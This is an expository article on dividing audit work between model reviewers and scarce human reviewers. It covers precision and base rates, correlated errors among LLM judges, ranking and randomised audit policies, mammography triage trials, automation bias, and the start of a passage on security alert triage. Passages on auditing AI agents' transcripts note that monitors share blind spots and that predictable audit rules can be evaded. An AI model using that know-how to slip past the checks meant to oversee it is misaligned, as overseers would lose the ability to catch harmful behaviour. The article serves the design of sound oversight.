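# Dividing audit work between models that review everything and humans who review little

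## The problem and the arithmetic of two-stage review

To audit is to check a large body of records for errors, fraud or other harm. The auditors are usually people who can read only a small part of the records. Tax agencies audit returns, hospitals audit the logs of who opened which patient's file, and AI companies audit transcripts of what their models did. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, report that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center opened patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day. Automatic rules raised more than 30,000 alerts about these accesses, far more than the privacy officers could investigate, and the vast majority of the alerts concerned routine work.

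Many organisations therefore review in two stages. A *model reviewer*, which is an AI model or a simpler classifier, examines all or nearly all items cheaply but makes frequent errors. It puts a *flag* on each item that may contain the problem. The *unflagged items* are the rest, including the real problems it missed. A *human reviewer*, who is skilled but slow, then examines a few items. The arithmetic starts from the assumption that this person judges them well, which is less safe when real problems are very rare. *Review capacity* is the number of items, or hours of reading, that the humans can manage in a given period.

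In a hypothetical case, a company holds 100,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work. Unknown to the company, 20 of them contain something harmful, so the *base rate*, the share of all items that contain the problem, is 0.02%. The model reviewer has a *recall* (called "sensitivity" in medicine) of 90%, so it catches 18 of the 20. Its *false-positive rate* is 2%, so it also flags one in fifty clean transcripts. The humans can read only 200 transcripts and must choose which ones.

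### Finding problems and estimating how common they are

The answer depends on what the audit is for. One purpose is to find individual problems so that somebody can fix them. Another is to estimate how common problems are, which an organisation needs to know to tell whether things are getting worse.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses separate audits to collect unpaid tax and to estimate the "tax gap" between what people owe and what they pay. To collect unpaid tax, the agency favours returns that a risk model predicts will need a large correction. To estimate the tax gap, it audits about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line, from a *stratified sample*, which is a random sample drawn at different rates from different groups and reweighted afterwards. The agency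 does not use the risk-selected audits to estimate how much income people misreport. Returns that an auditor picks because they look bad are presumably worse than average, and nobody can work out how much worse from those returns alone.

Financial auditors work under the same restriction. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets their standards. Its *AS 1105* lets them test every item, pick out suspicious ones or draw a sample, but results from the picked items "cannot be projected to the entire population". Its *AS 2315* tells auditors to examine individually any item too important to leave to sampling and to sample from the rest, where every item must have a chance of being selected.

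Random reading is close to useless for finding rare problems. If the humans in the example read 200 transcripts at random, they find 0.04 harmful ones on average, so they would have to read 5,000 to expect one. The same 200 transcripts are more useful for estimating the base rate. If all of them are clean, a standard shortcut called the rule of three puts the base rate below 3/200, or 1.5%, with 95% confidence. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detectors for AI agents that spend money, uses the same rule to report zero false alarms in 80 cases as a rate of "at most 3.8%". For the company, 1.5% means at most 1,500 harmful transcripts, which is a valid bound but 75 times the true number.

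### What a flag is worth

Reading flagged transcripts does better, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Out of all items, the model correctly flags a share *rb* and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *b*). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really contain the problem:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

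In the example, the model flags 18 harmful transcripts and 2% of the 99,980 clean ones, for a total of about 2,018 flags and a precision of 0.9%. If the humans read 200 of these flags at random, they will see 1.8 harmful transcripts on average. That is about 45 times as many as they would see in 200 transcripts drawn at random from the full set, but it still leaves about 18 of the 20 undiscovered.

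A model with 90% recall can still produce flags that are mostly wrong, but people easily assume that each flag is probably right. Doctors often make the same mistake about medical tests. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this kind. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. Hefter and colleagues also repeat an example from Germany's public health institute, about a rapid Covid test with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate. If 0.05% of the people tested are infected, 2.0% of positive results are correct, compared with 81.6% if 10% are infected.

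So precision depends on both the model and the pile of items it reviews. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating recall and the false-positive rate as stable properties of a test, while granting that in practice they can vary with the population. Precision always changes with the base rate. If the company's engineers had tested their model on a set in which half the transcripts were harmful, they would have measured a precision of 98%, but its precision on the real pile is 0.9%.

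The formula also shows that engineers should focus on reducing false positives rather than raising recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% lifts precision from 0.9% to 8.3%, so 200 random flags would contain about 16 harmful transcripts instead of 1.8. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about their labelling model at the image-sharing company Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They tune the model's instructions to reduce false positives while keeping recall above a set minimum.

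### Estimating the base rate from flags

The same relation runs backwards. If *p* is the share of all items that the model flags, then *p* = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*), and solving for the base rate gives

$$b = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to large language models (LLMs) that grade other models' work. With the example's numbers, the estimator gives a count of exactly 20 harmful transcripts, apparently without anyone having to read them.

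The method requires a very precise value of *f*. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 2% but the company believes it is 1.9%. It would then estimate 133 harmful transcripts from the same 2,018 flags. If it believed the rate was 2.1%, it would estimate minus 94. To get the count right to within 20, the company would need to know *f* to within about 0.02 percentage points, which would require humans to label most of the transcripts. When the problem is common, the method tolerates much more error in *f*.

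In practice, auditors estimate *r* and *f* from human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which people and the model both judge a calibration set and comparing their judgments gives the model's error rates. A study of British police logs, *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), used human readings of 250 text segments to correct a model's labels on 3,850. The correction lowered the estimated frequency of every type of vulnerability, because the model had been oversensitive. The error margins stayed wide, especially for the rarer types. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in the human labels directly affect the model's measured recall and false-positive rate. An auditor can correct for these errors only if the human error rates are known and the humans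 and the model err independently.

No formula can correct the results when the model reviewer flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that reported zero defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. When *p* is zero, the estimator returns zero or less regardless of the true defect rate, so a model reviewer's report of no defects is not evidence that a batch has none.

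Dobi and colleagues rely less on the flags. Each day they draw a random sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score. A small constant in the formula keeps every item's chance above zero. They then divide each result by the item's chance of selection, so the risk score makes the sample more efficient without biasing the estimate. An LLM labels the sampled items and policy specialists check its work. But reweighting can make the estimate depend heavily on a single item. If the invented company's humans read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts, each flagged one represents about 20 transcripts and each unflagged one about 980. A single harmful transcript among the unflagged hundred would raise the estimate by about 980. Most of the time there would be none, and the estimate would be too low.

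### A second filter

To find more than 1.8 harmful transcripts, the company could have another model filter the flagged transcripts before humans read them. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads all 2,018 and passes on 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the clean ones. The humans then recognise 95% of the harmful transcripts that reach them.

| Stage | Transcripts left | Harmful ones left | Precision | Share of the original 20 |
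|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pile | 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% | 100% |
| After the first model | 2,018 | 18 | 0.9% | 90% |
| After the second filter | 114 | 14.4 | 12.6% | 72% |
| After the human reading | – | 13.7 | – | 68% |

The last figure is the *end-to-end recall*, the share of real problems that pass every filter and are recognised by a human. It is the product of the recall at each stage, 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, so each extra filter can only lower it. Five filters that each keep 90% of the real problems together keep 59%. In exchange, the humans have 114 transcripts to read, comfortably within their capacity, and find 13.7 harmful ones, compared with 1.7 if they read 200 random flags.

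Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many flags the staff can read. If they could read all 2,018, the company would do better to drop the second filter, because end-to-end recall would be 86%. Recall is the same with or without the filter when staff can read about 1,600 flags. A company near that point could also use the second model to sort the flags without discarding any.

Medicine has used this arrangement for decades, most notably in HIV testing. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains that everyone first takes a highly sensitive test, and only those who test positive take a more specific one, which may cost more. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) works through the example of Covid testing, where a rapid test with 70% sensitivity and a laboratory test with 90% sensitivity together detect 63% of infections.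 Among 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, the pair produces 48 false positives, compared with 2,400 for the rapid test alone, and misses 7,400 infected people. Swapping the order of the tests changes the cost but not the accuracy.

### When filters make the same mistakes

The multiplication in the table is exact because the 80% and the 5% describe the second model's performance on flagged transcripts. Engineers often measure each filter separately on ordinary test data and then multiply. This is valid only if the filters err independently. For dependent tests the combined recall is *r*₁*r*₂ plus a covariance term, which measures how far the two tests' results on real cases move together. (*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an infection in sheep, gives the formulas.)

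When two models review in series, shared errors on harmful transcripts raise their combined recall. If the second model mostly misses transcripts that the first has already missed, combined recall is higher than the product of the separate recalls. With separate recalls of 90% and 80%, the product is 72%, but combined recall can be anywhere from 70% to 80%.

Shared errors make a second model less useful for filtering out false flags on clean transcripts. If the two models' errors are independent, a second model with a 5% false-positive rate cuts 2,000 false flags to 100. If it wrongly flags every clean transcript that the first model did, all 2,000 remain and humans have just as much to read. Shared errors also limit how many of the first model's misses can be caught by running another model over all the transcripts and keeping everything that either one flags. Two models with recalls of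 90% and 80% jointly miss 2% of real problems if their errors are independent, but 10% if the weaker model misses everything the stronger one does.

AI models tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even across providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models and among models from one developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and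 a different type of AI judge were wrong in the same places, and that chaining them gained little. Multiplying the error rates of separate tests is therefore likely to underestimate how many false flags an auditor will get.

### Which items to read first

So far the humans have picked flags at random. Most model reviewers can also give a score, and then the humans can start at the top. For finding problems, the sensible rule is to read first the items with the highest value of

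$$\frac{\text{probability of harm} \times \text{severity}}{\text{minutes of reading}}$$

If a transcript takes five minutes to review and has a 10% chance of a minor problem (severity 1), its expected severity is 0.02 per minute of review. If another takes four minutes and has a 2% chance of a serious problem (severity 10), its expected severity is 0.05 per minute, so it goes first even though it is less likely to have a problem.

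The idea has a long history in library search. *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) examined the principle that a search system should list documents in order of their probability of being useful, and showed that it holds only under certain assumptions. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a recent version for AI output. Its formula multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by the severity of the error and by how readily a reviewer could correct it, then divides by the cost of review. Filling a fixed number of hours with items of different lengths is a knapsack problem, and taking the items with the best ratio first only approximates the best solution. The difference is small when there are hundreds of short items and no very long ones.

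Park and colleagues tested the rule on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula caught almost the same number of wrong answers, but the risk ranking picked about 43 that a reviewer could correct from the available evidence, while the full formula picked about 102. In one run, however, the formula left unread every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because such errors are hard to repair, and the total severity of the remaining errors was higher than under the risk ranking. Including fixability in the formula therefore means choosing to leave some serious problems unreviewed because they are hard to fix. That term probably does not belong in the formula for transcripts of harmful behaviour, where knowing about a problem matters even if nobody can undo it.

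How much reviewers find with a ranking depends on how far down they read. The fraud detector in *Agentic Commerce Bench* had a recall of 0.26 at a review budget of 1% and 0.69 at 20%, with no improvement between 5% and 10%. Its scores were also coarse, and a fair number of clean sessions tied for the highest score. Reviewers can only pick at random among sessions with the same score.

### What the ranking rule neglects

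The rule values each item by itself, which Robertson had already identified as the main weakness of ranking by probability. Ten near-identical transcripts of one failure may all rank at the top, though a reader learns almost nothing from the tenth. The rule also leaves unflagged items unreviewed, so reviewers never find out what the model misses. For this reason, lawyers sample the documents that their software has set aside. In historical IRS data, Henderson and colleagues found that always auditing the returns with the highest predicted payoff brought in good revenue but badly biased the estimate of the tax gap. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. They also devised a way to select returns at random in proportion to risk, which removes the bias and brings in comparable revenue, though the estimates fluctuate more.

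Inaccurate scores are a separate problem. If a model overstates all its probabilities by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. Uneven errors can change the ranking, especially when the probabilities are multiplied by severity. The worst case is a wrong answer given with high confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which answers to financial questions a person should check. When 20% of answers were reviewed, rankings based on the model's expressed confidence caught between 7% and 25% of the confidently wrong ones, while random selection would catch 20%. Classifiers that read the model's internal activations caught 26% to 40%, but still missed most of them.

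Some people or programs learn the rule and work around it. If a hospital always investigates the most serious type of alert first and runs out of time before the minor ones, a snooping employee can avoid investigation by triggering only a minor one. Yan and colleagues model this as a game in which the auditor commits to a policy, and the would-be violator observes it and weighs the gain from snooping against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Their solution randomises the order in which auditors investigate the types of alert and caps the time for each type. On the Vanderbilt logs and a set of credit applications, it outperformed policies that did not account for the violator's reasoning. Randomising cannot make up for a tiny budget, however. In the model in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), everyone misreports when audit capacity is below a certain threshold.

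PCAOB's *AS 2301* also requires financial auditors to make their testing less predictable by varying their procedures from year to year, for instance by testing some items outside their usual selection criteria. In the transcript example, the second filter leaves the humans with 86 spare readings, which they could use for transcripts that no ranking would have chosen.

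## Breast cancer screening with AI triage

Health services in many countries regularly invite women for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Roughly six in a thousand women screened turn out to have cancer. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's images. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to call the woman back for further tests, which may end in a biopsy. Screening staff call this step "recall", but "callback" avoids confusion with the statistical term.

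Double reading finds few additional cancers for the work it takes. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. With AI triage, a second reader reviews only the images most likely to show cancer.

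### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on triage comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

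The AI also advised the readers. They could see the score from the start, and for scores of 8 and above the program could mark suspicious spots. Readers were supposed to turn on these marks only after a first look without them. The program labelled roughly the top 1% of exams "extra high risk", and readers were told to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
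|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They called back 83 more women, 76 more with cancer and seven more without it.

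The cancers were heavily concentrated in the examinations with high scores. Lång and colleagues break down the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. They also assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, so we can calculate the reading time per cancer detected.

| AI score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | 6 | about 100 hours |
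| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | 30 | about 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | 208 | about 33 minutes |

If a score of 10 counts as a flag, the flag's precision was 7%. Precision was 28% for the 490 "extra high risk" examinations, which contained 56% of all the cancers that the group's radiologists found. Radiologists still spent most of their remaining reading time on low-scoring examinations, where they would read about 5,000 to find one cancer.

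Fewer readings found more cancers, probably because the AI also gave the readers advice. Triage alone cannot explain the result, since removing a reader does not by itself help anyone see more. Hernström and colleagues say they showed readers the scores to make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. But the trial compared the scores, marks and triage combined with ordinary double reading, so it cannot separate their effects. It also involved only 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced, and used only one make of mammography machine and one AI program.

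### What interval cancers reveal

An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, usually because the woman notices a symptom. Screening programmes count these cancers because their discovery does not depend on how the readers or the AI judged the images. If a woman was cleared but later finds a lump that proves to be cancer, the cancer registry will record it. Few other kinds of audit have a second source of information about the items that nobody flagged.

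Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported MASAI's main outcome, the interval cancer rate, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control group (about 93). The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met that goal but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive only.

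With interval cancers counted as misses, recall was 80.5% (338/(338 + 82)) in the AI group and 73.8% (262/(262 + 93)) in the control group. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

The comparison of recall is uncertain because two randomly assigned groups of the same size should contain about the same number of cancers, but the totals were 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. If the control group also had about 420, then 65 were still undiscovered and its recall was only about 62%. If the extra 65 in the AI group were slow-growing lesions that would never have caused harm, that group's recall for cancers that matter was about 77%. Some of the gap may also be chance. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of *in situ* cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless, which is evidence against the extra cancers being harmless, though they did find nine more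 *in situ* cancers of intermediate grade.

The number of interval cancers is also an imperfect measure of reading errors. Some interval cancers grow so fast that there was nothing to see at screening. Radiologists who looked back at the screening images from 119 Swiss cases found visible signs in only 37, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025). Counting interval cancers also leaves out misses that the next screening round catches first. In Norway, *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* examined 1,225 cancers found at screening and classified 22% of them as missed at the previous round. Another 32% had shown minor signs.

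### The German PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites and kept two readers for every examination. The AI, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged the 57% of examinations that looked least suspicious as "normal". If a radiologist passed one of the most suspicious 1.5% as healthy, a "safety net" warning marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

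Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the warning appeared for 2,233 examinations. Readers changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second reader might have caught some of them. Readers also found 20 cancers among the images the AI had tagged as normal. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Callback rates were almost the same.

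The adjustment matters a great deal because women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use Vara's viewing software, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. As a result, the control group contained more of the suspicious images.

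Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to combinations of readers and AI tags that appeared about equally often in both groups. Before this adjustment, the AI group had more callbacks than the other group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), and afterwards it had slightly fewer (37.4 against 38.3). They also ran the analysis on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and it showed almost none.

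This adjustment is careful, but it can only balance the factors that the researchers recorded. If radiologists also switched viewers for images that looked odd in ways nobody recorded, the adjustment would not remove that difference. PRAIM therefore provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial could that the AI caused the extra detections. It also had no follow-up data on interval cancers when Eisemann and colleagues published, so recall could not yet be estimated.

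### Verification bias

Readers dismissed 1,156 of PRAIM's safety-net warnings. Unless a colleague objected, those women had no further tests, and it is not yet known how many of them had cancer. The same is true of almost everyone with a clear result, because only suspicious cases get the definitive test. A researcher who treats all the others as healthy will overestimate recall, an error statisticians call *verification bias*.

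Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The radiologists catch 42, and biopsies confirm these. The other 18 women get a clear result. A researcher later runs an AI on the same images. It flags 38 of the 42 known cancers and 6 of the 18 missed ones.

| Cancers the researcher counts | Number | Flagged by the AI | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed after screening | 42 | 38 | 90% |
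| Also those that surface within two years | 54 | 42 | 78% |
| All cancers | 60 | 44 | 73% |

The first row is too optimistic because cancers that radiologists can detect tend to be the ones that an AI can detect too. The error is worse for the radiologists, whose measured recall would be 42 out of 42. Because of the same bias, the AI's 6 correct flags on cancers that radiologists missed would count as false positives.

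Real figures show the same pattern. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the AI version used in MASAI, where 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of the interval cancers did. Researchers still disagree about which cancers to count. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening* compared six studies, of which two counted only cancers found at screening and four also counted interval cancers from 12 or 24 months of follow-up.

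Longer follow-up generally lowers estimated recall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The first human reader's recall was 44%, and the AI's was 54%. Some of the cancers counted probably did not exist or were not visible on the day of the mammogram, so these figures may understate how well both performed. Recall figures from studies with different follow-up periods are not comparable.

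A more direct remedy is to give a better test to some women whose mammograms were read as negative. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports a Swedish trial in which researchers selected women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and offered a random subset of them a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. This finds missed cancers efficiently but gives no information about women with low scores.

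### Radiologists miss more when cancer is rare

In the transcript example, the invented company's human reviewers recognised 95% of the harmful transcripts that reached them. Radiologists in screening do worse. In MASAI's control group, two radiologists read every examination and caught about three quarters of the known cancers, and only a quarter of the women they called back had cancer. That is acceptable in screening because women who are called back have further tests, and a biopsy determines whether they have cancer. An audit with no equivalent of a biopsy would have to treat the human's judgment as the final answer.

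Radiologists miss cancers partly because cancers are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported noticing that a case did not belong. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers and everybody knew it was a study.

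The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see. False alarms rose from 20% of healthy cases in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. The pattern suggests that people who rarely find anything demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm and stop searching sooner.

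Evans and colleagues admit that the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, but argue that this was unavoidable because clinicians would notice at once if half their patients had cancer. They think motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since radiologists should try harder for apparently real patients than for an experiment. Other researchers had found in a laboratory that rarity did not change how well radiologists could tell sick patients from healthy ones overall. Both results can hold if rarity changes only how suspicious an image must look before a reader acts.

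If the effect is real, triage changes how well humans read as well as what they read. In MASAI, readers found cancer in one in 14 examinations with a score of 10, more than ten times the average for the group. Readers who know this should miss less. In the low-risk pile, the rate of known cancers was one in 5,000, far below the prevalence at which radiologists missed 30% of cancers in Evans's experiment. The six cancers that readers found there may therefore be an undercount, and a human check on such a pile probably misses more than people would expect.

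Evans and colleagues also suggest using their method as a routine audit. A hospital could keep adding known cases to the daily workload and measure directly how many its readers catch. This avoids verification bias because the auditor already knows the right answers, but the result depends on how well the planted cases resemble the ones that readers miss.

### When the AI is wrong

The AI's advice can also make human readers less accurate. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one would have judged differently without it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 cases. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists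 chose the correct category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Less experienced readers did worse.

The most dangerous error in a triage system is a false all-clear. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment on this kind of error. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median reader's recall fell from 71% to 39%. Readers were less likely to look at the cancer at all, and looked for less time when they did. A human reader may therefore not catch what the AI misses, because the AI's output can change where the human looks.

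Experience may help readers resist false flags. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans that the AI had wrongly marked as unremarkable when they couldn't see the marks, but only 23% when they could. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. This evidence is weak, because the study had only three readers at each level of experience and 20 scans, and it applies only to false flags. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing the AI's output. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

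It is harder to tell how much of this happens in hospitals. Lång and colleagues argue that MASAI's readers did not defer too much, because their false-positive rate did not rise. The readers called back only 39% of the "extra high risk" women, despite the instruction. But a higher false-positive rate would only show excessive trust in flags. Excessive trust in low scores would lead to missed cancers. The interval cancer rate is better evidence of those, and it was no higher with AI. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow with time.

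A large study of another disease suggests how radiologists' responses to AI might change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They might have learned when the AI was right, or stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too blunt a measure to separate the two explanations.

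To limit the problem, PRAIM's software withheld the safety-net warning until the radiologist had made a first judgment, but it showed the "normal" tag beforehand. Among examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, readers found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. This difference would be expected if the tag made readers less careful, but the comparison is based on 45 cancers, and the radiologists chose which images to read in which viewer.

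### Advising readers or assigning cases

If AI advice can mislead, it may be better to let the AI decide some cases alone and give the others to humans without any AI input. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, based on an experiment with 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The researchers used the average judgment of five specialists as the correct answer, partly to avoid verification bias, since every patient got the same assessment. However, this standard measures agreement with experts, not the presence of disease.

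The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates did move towards the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when they were confidently negative and reduced it when they were uncertain. They also made the radiologists about 4% slower. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

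Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two mistakes. One is that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In the model that best fitted their answers, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 and their own judgment 0.88, whereas ideal reasoning would give each a weight of 1. This underweighting is the opposite of automation bias. Alone, it would only have reduced the benefit of the AI's advice, because good evidence helps even when it gets too little weight.

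The other mistake, which explains the harm, was that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, a prediction based on the same shadow adds little evidence, and counting the shadow twice leads to overconfidence. When the AI's probability of disease was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates after seeing it, while a correct calculation would have lowered them.

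Given these mistakes, the calculated best policy sends most cases either to the AI alone or to an unassisted human. For airspace opacity, a common finding, humans would review about half of cases if missing the disease were very costly, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to humans with AI assistance.

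In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same data with a different measure and a wider set of 15 findings. Accuracy rose only from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more, and so did those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Both patterns were weaker and no longer statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists. A hospital might do better to choose which radiologists get AI advice than to give it to everyone. But Martin's results are associations, so they do not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help.

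MASAI seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, since its radiologists had AI advice and found many more cancers. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. MASAI's program marked the suspicious spot, while the chest X-ray program gave only probabilities. MASAI's radiologists also had instructions for handling the highest scores, and its triage assigned those images a second reader. They used the system for months and during that time learned the outcomes of the women they called back. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment read unsorted cases, so we can learn little from it about systems that sort cases first. Agarwal and colleagues note that sorting may change what readers expect.

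Mammography data can be used to estimate the effects of full assignment, where AI alone clears low-risk examinations. If MASAI had done this for examinations with scores of 1 to 7, it would have avoided about two thirds of the AI group's remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found. Eisemann and colleagues ran a similar calculation for PRAIM, assuming that nobody read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection was still 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and callbacks fell by 15%. Both calculations count only cancers that readers found, so they cannot show how many more went undetected among the low-risk examinations, though the present system misses those cancers too.

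The stronger objection is that a threshold may stop working when conditions change. When the Google system ran live at 12 British sites, without influencing any decisions, its scores had shifted enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. A shift like this can cause some cancers to score below the threshold. If no human reads those scans, the first sign may be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later.

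## Alert triage in security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers for intruders. Sensors examine all network traffic and record activity on individual machines. Fixed rules and statistical models raise an alert when these records match a known attack or depart from normal behaviour. First-line ("tier 1") analysts read the alerts and close or escalate each one. Specialists investigate the escalated alerts, and some also hunt for intruders who set off no alert.

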